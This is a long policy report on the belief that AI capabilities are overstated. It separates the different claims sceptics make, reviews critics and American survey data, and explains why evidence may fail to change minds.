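# Responding to the belief that AI capabilities are overstated: policy and communication options and the evidence for them

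## What does it mean to say AI is overstated, and when is that wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing software or reading a medical scan. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, most public argument about AI has concerned large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and use this to answer questions and carry out tasks. The companies that build these models and outside organisations that test them publish figures for what the models can do, and these figures have risen quickly. Many members of the public and some policymakers doubt the figures and say that AI is overstated.

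People who say AI is overstated are sometimes right, but they can mean at least four things: that current systems perform poorly, that progress is slow or has stopped, that the economic effects will be small or late, or that AI isn't really intelligent, whatever it does. A fact that refutes one of these claims may not affect the others. People on both sides of the argument switch between them in a single conversation.

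What someone thinks AI can do also differs from how much they fear it and what they want done about it. A *capability* is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, regardless of how widely people use it or what it earns. A *capability belief* is a person's estimate of what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. *Risk perception* is how likely or how serious the person thinks harm from AI is, and a *policy preference* is the government action on AI that the person supports. Several prominent critics rate AI's capabilities low but its dangers high, even though a more capable system might seem more dangerous and more in need of regulation.

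### What would count against each claim

The claim that current systems perform poorly is about tasks, so the evidence against it should be a result on a named task, under conditions others could repeat, compared with a sensible baseline (usually what people manage today, not perfection). An average score can still mislead. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, gives the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, with 70% accuracy. One such agent might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm can hand it those tasks. Another might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which Narayanan calls pretty useless for deployment. The two would get the same score on every agent benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that he and his colleagues examined.

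Refuting the claim that AI progress is overstated requires a series of scores from successive systems on the same test, or on tests of matched difficulty. Neither a single impressive result nor a disappointing product launch shows how fast AI is improving.

Testing the economic claim requires data on software shipped, profits, wages and hiring, preferably from firms that use AI and similar firms that do not, because test scores cannot refute it. The "late" version is harder to test, since nobody in 2026 can refute a forecast about 2045, but someone who holds it should at least be able to name what they expect to see by 2028.

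Another claim, that AI is not really intelligent, depends on how intelligence is defined. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), an argument about language, the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task does not make a system intelligent. By that standard no test result could count against the claim, so it is a claim about words or about minds, and someone can hold it while accepting every published score. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, use a definition that could be tested. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and keep to an older definition of it as robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.

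### Morris's framework, and whom it calls deniers

In *VET*, a University of Washington paper, Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) proposes sorting public talk about AI along three dimensions. *Valence* is how good or bad the speaker takes AI to be. *Effectiveness* is how accurate, reliable and powerful the speaker thinks it is. *Trajectory* is how fast the speaker expects AI to advance technically, be adopted, and affect society. Combinations of these dimensions produce four common narratives.

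| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow |

The framework is useful, mostly because it separates claims that newspaper columns combine. The performance claim belongs under effectiveness, the progress claim under technical trajectory, and the economic claim under adoption and impact. But Morris also classifies the view that AI is much less "intelligent" than people as low effectiveness, which groups a writer who objects only to the word *intelligent* with one who thinks chatbots cannot add.

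A second difficulty is that Morris classifies what people say without considering how they treat evidence. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and found it hopeless may sound like a denier but just be out of date. A narrower term, *capability denial*, is more useful for deciding how to respond to a person. It means rejecting a well-measured capability even after seeing the evidence for it.

Her own evidence against denial also addresses more than one claim. She cites new solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, which are evidence of performance, and ChatGPT's hundred million users within two months, which shows that people wanted to try it.

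Morris puts Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), under denial, along with the psychologist Gary Marcus. She puts Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor under normalcy for their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, though she also cites a 2024 work of theirs among the arguments typical of denial.

### The critics in their own terms

Bender makes several objections to how people talk about AI that benchmarks do not address. Her central complaint is that people talk about it as though it were one thing. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. With Inie, she argues that verbs such as "think" and "understand" oversell the systems and hide the people answerable for them, and that one should ask what a system is good for, not what it is good at. In the headline of a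 February 2026 El País interview, as listed on Bender's University of Washington press page, Bender and Hanna say that readers of machine-written text imagine a mind behind it where there are only numbers.

A person can consistently believe that AI is ineffective and that people are adopting it dangerously fast, although Morris sees a tension between these two claims in denial narratives. An employer can replace good workers with a bad system if the sales pitch is good enough, and someone who fears this believes AI's capabilities are low and its risks are high.

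Bender does sometimes make a claim about performance. In a November lecture at Harvey Mudd College, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers to questions (reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). Taken literally, this is false and easy to check, since a random device does not get long runs of hard problems right. She may instead mean that nothing in the system aims at truth, so a correct answer is a kind of accident however often it happens. That would be the claim about intelligence again, but a listener who takes the comparison literally will come away with a false belief about what the model can do.

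Marcus is harder to fit under Morris's definition of denial, which is the view that AI technologies are not and can never be intelligent as humans are, and therefore cannot work as promised. He told the South Korean business daily 아시아경제 in January 2026 that AGI is possible, but will require combining neural networks with older methods that handle explicit symbols and rules. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro accept that AI has achieved strong benchmark results and, in some cases, correctly solved open problems in mathematics. They deny only that this amounts to general intelligence. Morris does note that Marcus's version is "more focused". The label is easier to apply to his headlines, such as one she quotes that calls generative AI a scam, than to his arguments.

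Marcus's latest case is mainly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) writes that training costs keep rising, competition has pushed prices down, and profits remain elusive for developers. He adds that the models are unreliable and that, even if they are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. These claims can be disputed, but he does not reject any measurement in making them.

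His view of progress is easier to challenge. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an October 2025 keynote in which he argued that scaling, the tendency of models to improve with more data and computing power, is an empirical trend that has already begun to fade. If he meant that capability gains would slow, the prediction fared badly over the following year. He may have meant only that added data and computing power improve models less than they used to, which test scores can't settle because developers have also changed their training methods.

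Marcus also shows that someone can doubt AI's capabilities and still take its risks seriously. He thinks language models are overrated, and in the Korean interview he doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. But he considers serious harm through disinformation, bioterrorism or military misjudgement realistic, and he expects AI to displace workers in earnest in about twenty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to being grouped with AI skeptics. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in the keynote, and he placed AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) likewise writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they never called AI unimportant and compared it to electricity, the car and the internet. Their argument is about the steps between a model and an economic effect. Developers improve the methods, companies build products, early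 users experiment, and organisations then rebuild themselves around the technology. The last step takes decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one until they rearranged the whole factory, which took 40 years to work out.

Morris also attributes a fairly slow *technical* trajectory to normalcy, which fits Narayanan poorly. In July 2026, a month after her paper, he said that capability had risen sharply over about two years of models from three leading companies, while reliability, which his group measures separately, had gained only five or ten percentage points. He does make a firm prediction, though. The list of essays that Narayanan and Kapoor keep up to date in *At a glance* includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", which is more than any evidence to date could establish. Even so, their opponents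 mostly disagree with them about AI's eventual impact. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts the reliability gap and the slow spread into safety-critical work, but says Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change human life.

In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention and urge readers not to skip the hard work of governance. A person can think AI is as big as the industrial revolution and still doubt that it needs emergency measures.

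### The people who speak of denial

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, distinguishes three kinds of denialism in the press: that AI is incompetent, that it is a mere "stochastic parrot", and that it will have little economic effect. Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 to describe a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk's strongest argument is against the charge of incompetence. He concedes that chatbots invent quotations, but points out that this is a poor reason to ignore everything they do well.

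Mounk's label of "denial" does not fit either side of the disagreement about economics, because both accept the same facts and differ about the forecast. Mounk himself writes that AI has so far brought neither the mass disruption of office work nor the promised productivity gains. He attributes this to firms needing to reorganise before they can benefit from a technology, which is nearly what Narayanan and Kapoor say. He expects the effects to arrive suddenly, while they expect them to grow gradually over decades.

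Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, goes further in a guest post for VentureBeat. He treats talk of "AI slop", of a bubble and of progress that has "hit the wall" as one phenomenon, which he attributes to people wanting to deny that humans are losing their cognitive supremacy. That may be true of some people, but he offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and a comforting belief can still be true. He also groups together three different claims, since "slop" is a complaint about quality, "the wall" is about progress, and "bubble" is about investment. Against the bubble claim, he cites a survey in which 85% of organisations raised their AI spending in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it again. This doesn't rule out a bubble, because people also spend heavily during bubbles.

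### One contrast, with numbers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI (June 2026) published a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can explain at most part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right as written, a system that solved all the others would have scored 58%, well above the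 5% that the best system scored.

The FrontierMath results are strong evidence against the progress claim. They are also strong evidence against the performance claim, but only for mathematics with checkable answers. Narayanan argues that AI remains much better at tasks with checkable results than at tasks without them, and FrontierMath tests the first kind. The results are not evidence about whether AI will save a hospital money, and anyone who agrees with Bender about intelligence can accept them without changing their view.

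*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no matching increase. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed flat at 37%. McKinsey's figures are self-reported, so they deserve some caution. Both findings support the modest economic claim that effects have been small so far.

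Simple arithmetic suggests that 30% more releases is roughly what one would expect from a tool that works very well on a third of a software engineer's job, rather than a sign that the systems perform poorly. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and then delivering it, maintaining it and answering for it, and AI does not speed up those parts. Suppose AI made the coding third 2.8 times as fast (a 180% rise) and left everything else unchanged. The whole job would then take about 79% of the old time, and output would rise by about 27%. This estimate is crude, because activity is not the same as speed and 180% was the top of the range.

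The missing downloads are a separate matter. They suggest that the extra software found few extra users, which is a fact about demand.

None of this justifies the stronger claim that economic effects will stay small. Morris points to a slowdown in hiring for junior programming jobs and to layoffs at software companies as early signs of a faster change. Narayanan replies that in every layoff his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI convenient to blame. They are at least arguing about the right kind of evidence, and hiring data over the next few years should help resolve their dispute.

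### A test for denial

*Calibrated scepticism* is doubt that is proportionate to the evidence and changes when the evidence does. Four questions separate it from capability denial.

1. Which capability does the statement deny? Try to rewrite it as "no AI system can do X under conditions Y". If nobody can, the statement concerns money, words or trust, and "denial" does not apply.
2. Has anyone measured X well, on a recent system?
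3. Has the speaker seen that measurement?
4. What result would change the speaker's mind, and when such a result arrives, does it?

The second question favours the sceptic whenever good measurements are missing. It also means that a fair judgement can become outdated. An essay in The Philosophical Salon that calls the "language models do not work" position untenable concedes that it had a certain logic two years earlier. Rebecca Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, illustrates both points. Her advice is a good example of calibrated scepticism. She tells organisations to ask what metrics exist, whether anyone independent has run them, and whether they can test the tool in-house before committing. But she cites a 2018 article for her claim that machine learning does less well at tasks needing nuanced judgement.

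Under the third question, many people do not count as denialists, because they have not looked at the evidence and so have not yet rejected it. Mounk's leading example of denialism is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said that she had never used ChatGPT. She may have good or bad reasons for disliking AI, but her dislike does not show that she has rejected the evidence of what it can do.

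The most common dismissal of AI, "it only predicts the next word", describes a mechanism, and no limit on performance follows from it without some further premise. The description is mostly true. Mounk calls the underlying fact uncontested, though "only" leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. Asking "So what can't it do?" helps to establish what the speaker means. A speaker who answers that nobody in there understands anything is making Bender's point and is denying no capability. One who answers that the model will sooner or later invent a legal citation, so a lawyer must check every one, is expressing calibrated scepticism and giving good advice. One who answers that it can therefore never solve a mathematics problem it has not seen before is making a claim about performance, and the FrontierMath result is strong evidence against that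 claim. The speaker might object that the problems may have leaked into the training data, which is a specific objection that an evaluator can investigate. It is capability denial if the speaker responds to the result just by repeating that the model only predicts the next word.

The claim about progress is that "AI has hit a wall," and the last year of test scores contradicts it as a general statement. Narayanan's measurements support the narrower claim that reliability has improved far less than capability, and someone who makes that claim would presumably change their view if the measurements changed. The sign of denial here is that someone never says in advance what result would prove them wrong, and then insists that each new result doesn't.

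"Companies are getting nothing out of it" is false, since 37% of the firms McKinsey surveyed report some effect on earnings. "Most companies see no effect on earnings yet" is accurate. Neither sentence denies a capability unless the speaker adds "which proves it can't do the work". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a factory owner in the first years of electricity could have had working motors and seen no change in his accounts.

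## How many people believe it, and who are they?

About one in five Americans think AI is overhyped. There is little sign that this belief is spreading. The share of Americans who say AI does various jobs worse than people has, if anything, fallen slightly. Dislike of AI is spreading, and pollsters and journalists often call both attitudes scepticism.

The evidence is all American and comes from few questions. The large polls of 2025 and 2026 mostly asked about trust, harm, jobs or use, and only a handful of their questions were about what AI can do.

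The most direct survey evidence comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. It asked those who had heard at least a little about AI whether what they had heard and read made AI seem a bigger deal than it really is, made it seem a smaller deal, or described it about right. 22% said bigger, 38% said smaller and 38% said about right, so people who thought AI was undersold outnumbered those who thought it was oversold by about 1.7 to one. But "bigger deal" is vague, and people who chose it could have been thinking of chatbots, share prices or the end of the world.

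### Performance and progress

YouGov (2026) came closer to measuring beliefs about AI's capabilities. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, it asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI now compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, with each person rating a random 15. More people said "better" than "worse" for only four: translating, creating software, predicting the weather and recommending content. On creating software, 34% said better, 24% worse and 20% about equal, while 23% were not sure. On running a business, 12% said better and 52% worse.

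Many of the "worse" answers are reasonable, such as that AI is worse than a surgeon at surgery. Even for software, "worse than a professional" is defensible if the respondent is thinking of the whole job, because Narayanan estimates that most of that job was never coding. The 24% therefore includes both people who underrate AI and people who judge it fairly, and the two groups can't be separated because the question doesn't specify a system or conditions.

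YouGov (2025) had asked 1,122 people about ten of the same tasks the previous August. On average across those ten, the share saying AI is better than professionals rose from 21% to 23%, and the share saying it is worse fell from 43% to 41%. Both changes are small enough to be noise. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey it runs with Bentley University, covers a longer period and shows a shift in the same direction. Americans still rate AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, but the share saying "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that shift was to "about as well", not to "better". Hiring recommendations were the exception, with no real change.

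Few people think AI is developing more slowly than they expected. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, held on 19–23 March, in which 51% said AI was developing faster than they expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The share who said "not as fast" was between 5% and 10% in every party, generation, education and income group. That answer is the closest measure of how many people think AI has "hit a wall", but it is imperfect, because somebody who never expected much can answer "about as fast" and still think AI is useless.

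People expect AI to improve little over the next decade. YouGov's 2026 survey asked about 22 tasks, both today and in ten years. On average, 19% of people say AI is better than professionals today, and 23% say it will be in ten years. For translation, the figure drops from 47% to 45%. Some of this similarity must come from the format, since people working through a second long grid may just repeat their answers from the first. But if the answers are taken at face value, most Americans think AI has improved surprisingly fast and will now nearly stop improving.

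Ten-year expectations averaged 27% in August 2025 and were lower the following spring. For software, they fell from 44% to 37%. This could mean that the belief that AI capabilities are overstated is spreading, but the drop is weak evidence because YouGov also reversed the order of its questions. In August it asked about the next decade first, and in the spring it asked about the present first, which gave people a starting point to stay close to when they answered about the decade.

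Very few people believe that AI won't matter. Only 5% told YouGov in 2026 that AI will affect society a little or not at all. The claim that AI isn't really intelligent has more support. In July, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that 33% of 1,110 citizens said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. However, such questions may not reliably measure what people think of AI. In the same survey, 52% said AI thinks better than Trump, with Democrats likelier than Republicans to say so, and those respondents were presumably judging Trump rather than a language model.

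### What trust, harm and use leave out

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was advancing faster than expected, and 76% said they can trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. These answers are compatible, because a system can improve quickly and still invent facts. Trusting AI "only some of the time", as 49% of the sample did, is reasonable.

Another Quinnipiac question separates trust from capability more clearly. The pollster asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, then asked whose reading they would rely on. 81% wanted both, 14% only the human, and 3% only the AI. Because respondents were told to assume the AI was more accurate, their answers cannot reflect doubt about its capability. They might want someone to hold responsible, or might think that two readers would catch more than one would.

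Chatbot use is no better as a proxy, because people can use a chatbot and still think it mediocre. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording changed in between and the 2024 question went only to people who had heard of chatbots. People can also dislike AI while thinking it formidable. In Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which reports on the same survey, 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. An October poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives a similar figure of 64% for too quickly.

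Questions about money and expectations fall somewhere in between. In February, an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) found that a majority think companies invest too much in AI. These respondents may think the technology is weak, or they may want companies to spend the money on something else. Talker Research, a market-research firm, found that 48% said AI had only partially lived up to the capabilities described to them, and 30% said it had done so completely. This result deserves less weight than the Pew question, and each answer depends on what the respondent had heard about AI.

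Views on AI policy can also change without a change in how people expect AI to affect the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, in February–March and June–July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error.

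### A test against a measured result

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, unlike answers to polls about "better" and "worse". For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Two questions used the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for software tasks. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon on record was 1.5 hours.

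| Group | Median forecast: longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median forecast: year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December. It was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months left.

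So experts very probably underestimate AI capabilities too. The median expert expected the record to grow by 1.9 hours in eight months, and it grew by 1.6 hours within three weeks. However, the record rises when METR measures a model, and the model may have had the ability for some time before that. Some experts also surely guessed higher than the median. Still, anyone who cites the typical expert's forecast to correct the public would be using a figure that also looks too low.

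On the near-term question, the public did nearly as well as the experts. The gap is large on the longer-term question, where the public's median date for reaching 8 hours is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public's medians imply a sharp slowdown, from one doubling in about eight months (1.5 to 3 hours by December) to one every seven years or more (3 to 8 hours by 2037). The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, from a doubling every seven months to one roughly every three years. This is only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions need not describe any single person's view, but it matches the pattern in YouGov's results, where people accept the recent progress and don't expect it to continue.

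The public is also slow to revise its estimates. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times, by 0.20 among experts, and by 0.07 (from 7.18 to 7.25) among the public.

These figures may overstate how capable ordinary Americans expect AI to become. In the institute's public sample, 42% expect AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* describes an earlier Pew comparison in which only 17% of the public said so, against 56% of experts. Different answer options may explain part of the gap between the two public figures. But people who agree to make forecasts about AI for a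 research institute are probably keener on it than other Americans, whose capability forecasts may be even lower.

### Who doubts

YouGov's spring 2026 survey gives the best breakdown. These are the answers on creating software now.

| Group | AI better than professionals | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 21% | 31% | 20% |
| Aged 30–44 | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| Aged 45–64 | 38% | 20% | 24% |
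| Aged 65 and over | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Democrats | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| Republicans | 38% | 19% | 21% |
| No college degree | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| College degree | 41% | 19% | 19% |

Some of these groups contain only 150 to 200 people, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The age gap is big enough to take seriously, and it contradicts the common view that older people fail to keep up. The pattern doesn't hold for writing news articles, where 24% of under-30s say AI is better than professionals, compared with 14% of over-65s.

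Differences by party are more consistent. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above professionals at each of nine tasks, from translation to news writing, though the gap for content recommendations was only one point. Republicans are also more likely to use AI, according to YouGov's July poll.

Education is more closely related to whether people have an opinion about what AI can do than to what that opinion is. On scientific research, graduates were slightly more likely than others to call AI worse than professionals (42% against 36%), and much less likely to be unsure (13% against 22%). Many people are unsure, on software about as many as think AI is worse than professionals, and they haven't rejected the idea that AI is capable. Someone planning a public information campaign should probably think about them first.

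In July, people who use AI a lot were more likely to say that it beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity than people who rarely or never use it. Yet young adults rate AI lower on software than older adults do, even though they use it more (16% of under-30s told YouGov in spring that they never use it, compared with 37% of over-65s). Perhaps young people who use AI heavily are impressed and the rest of their generation is unusually dismissive. The published tables do not break down each age group by use, so they cannot be used to check this.

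Age patterns also vary between pollsters. Quinnipiac found Gen Z the most likely generation to expect fewer jobs because of AI, at 81%, while in YouGov's survey a week later only 55% of under-30s expected fewer, tied for the lowest share of any age group. CBS News (2026), polling in May, also found younger people less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Since results on young people's views about jobs conflict, a single survey's finding about their views of software needs confirmation from a second survey.

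None of these polls sampled legislators or officials, so they can't be used to estimate how many lawmakers think AI is overstated. The remaining evidence is anecdotal, mostly speeches, and is easy to misread. A lawmaker who votes against an AI bill may doubt AI's capabilities, or may rate them highly and want the country to have more of them. President Trump, for example, opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reports, so he seems to think the technology matters a great deal.

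### Hostile because AI is strong, or doubtful because hostile?

People might dislike AI because they think it is powerful, or they might dislike it for other reasons and then refuse to believe that it works. An official who wants to inform the public needs to know which, because more evidence of capability would deepen the first kind of hostility and have no effect on the second.

The trends favour the first explanation. Gallup found that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. If hostility caused widespread disbelief in AI's capabilities, ratings of its performance should have fallen, but they have risen slightly since 2023. When Gallup describes young people as becoming "more skeptical" of AI, it is referring to their answers to questions about harm, jobs and trust in businesses.

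When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words, only 9% said that AI is unproven or makes mistakes. More said that it makes people dependent, lazy or less able to think (22%) or worried about losing control of it (17%). In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who feel they know a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who feel they know hardly anything.

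Fear of job losses is weaker evidence than it looks. In YouGov's spring survey 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which sounds like belief in a powerful technology. But only 32% expected it to make American workers more productive, and 31% expected it to make them *less* productive. A good many people, then, seem to expect AI to take jobs without doing them well. (In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect job losses are gloomier about AI in other ways too.)

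The demographics of people who doubt AI's capabilities give mixed support to the idea that hostility to AI causes the doubt. Democrats and younger people rate AI's software skills lower than Republicans and older people do, and they are also more hostile to AI on several measures. But 58% of Democrats told Quinnipiac that AI is moving faster than they expected, compared with 51% of Republicans, which would be surprising if Democrats were in denial about AI. People over 65 rate AI's software skills highest, yet they are also the age group most in favour of much more regulation (57%, compared with 46% of people under 30).

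For the public as a whole, the first explanation fits better, though the second may describe a minority. To settle the question, researchers would need to ask the same people about both capability and harm more than once and see which answer changes first. Annenberg already has a suitable panel, with 1,241 people who answered both waves of its survey, but neither wave asked them what AI can do.

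## Why might good evidence fail to change the belief?

There are three common explanations for why a person might still believe an AI system can't do something after a well-run test shows that it can. The person may have had so little contact with strong systems that the result never reached them or means nothing to them. They may have heard it from a source they distrust. Or they may be protecting a belief that people like them are supposed to hold. The right response depends on the explanation. Someone who lacks contact needs to see a better system, and someone who distrusts companies needs to hear the result from another source. Neither will do much for someone who would lose friends by agreeing.

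### Little contact with strong systems

Some doubters may have stopped using chatbots years ago, so their impressions may be out of date. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, judging by Pew's February 2026 survey, and many who do may never have watched a system work through a long task.

Published scores don't easily make up for this, because a score surprises only people who know what machines could do before. Many people assume that computers have always been good at maths, so a result on FrontierMath seems unremarkable to them.

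The public knows little about how AI works. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a predefined set of rules, or through a form of intelligence replicating the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, the right answer, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing, even though a correct answer could earn them half a dollar or half a euro. The survey dates from late 2024, and people may know more now. Still, anyone who dismisses AI as a next-word predictor knows more about the mechanism than most respondents did, so lack of contact with the technology may not explain that person's belief.

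### Distrust of the source

People can also understand the evidence and reasonably ignore it. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, shows why.

Take a reader who gives a 20% probability to the claim that a new model can do some difficult job. The company selling the model announces that it can. The reader thinks the company would say so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, since it has something to sell. The new probability is the chance that the claim is true and the company asserts it, divided by the total chance that the company asserts it:

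(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

Now suppose an independent tester makes the same announcement. The reader thinks the tester would say so 90% of the time if the claim were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The reader started from the same belief and heard the same sentence both times, and no bias is involved. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the source is to speak when the claim is true than when it is false. That ratio is 1.125 for the company and 9 for the tester. The reader would have to hear from about 19 such companies to match one such tester, and each company would have to decide independently what to announce, which competing companies do not do.

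A company's silence is more informative than its claims of success. If this company did not make the claim, the reader's probability would fall from 20% to 11%, a bigger change than the claim produced. A company could therefore make its good news more believable by also publishing its bad news. If the reader then thought it would claim success only 40% of the time when it had none, its claim would raise the reader's probability to 36%.

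The reader's percentages might be wrong. Someone who assumes that the company controls the independent tester, and that the tester would also endorse a false claim 80% of the time, again reaches only 22%. Some people assume that everyone who calls AI powerful is trying to sell it, including those who warn that it is dangerous. Hardly anyone could then change their minds. In terms of Bayes' rule, their mistake is about how reliable the testers are, and a better test score won't correct it.

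### Identity-protective reasoning

*Identity-protective reasoning* means judging evidence by whether its conclusion fits the views of one's group. The law professor Dan Kahan and his co-authors argue that this can make sense for the person doing it. One person's opinion about climate change does not affect the climate, but it can greatly affect how colleagues treat them. Kahan's examples are an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. If everyone reasons this way, though, the public fails to agree on facts it needs.

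Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, compared this idea with a simpler one, that people worry too little about the climate because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They measured science literacy with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and numeracy, the ability to use numbers, with 14 word problems. They also sorted people by their values into "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference, and "egalitarian communitarians", who tend to dislike rank and accept collective interference.

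Concern fell very slightly as knowledge rose, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). It should have risen if ignorance were the cause of low concern. Values made far more difference. Hierarchical individualists put the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians put it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people with higher combined scores in science literacy and numeracy, because higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

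The study is famous for the widening, but the widening was small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern. The study also compared different people at one moment, so it can't show that knowledge changed anyone's views.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, followed it with an experiment. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some, the study was about a skin cream and whether rashes got better. For others, it was about cities that banned concealed handguns and whether crime fell. The researchers also swapped the column headings at random, so the correct answer could favour either side. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version of the problem with these invented figures:

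| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without | 107 | 21 |

Most people notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that gun control increases crime. The right method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better.

In Kahan's experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Liberals and conservatives both did better on the gun question when the correct answer suited their side, by 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 among highly numerate people. Kahan's explanation is that highly numerate people check the table carefully when the easy answer is unwelcome and stop early when it is welcome.

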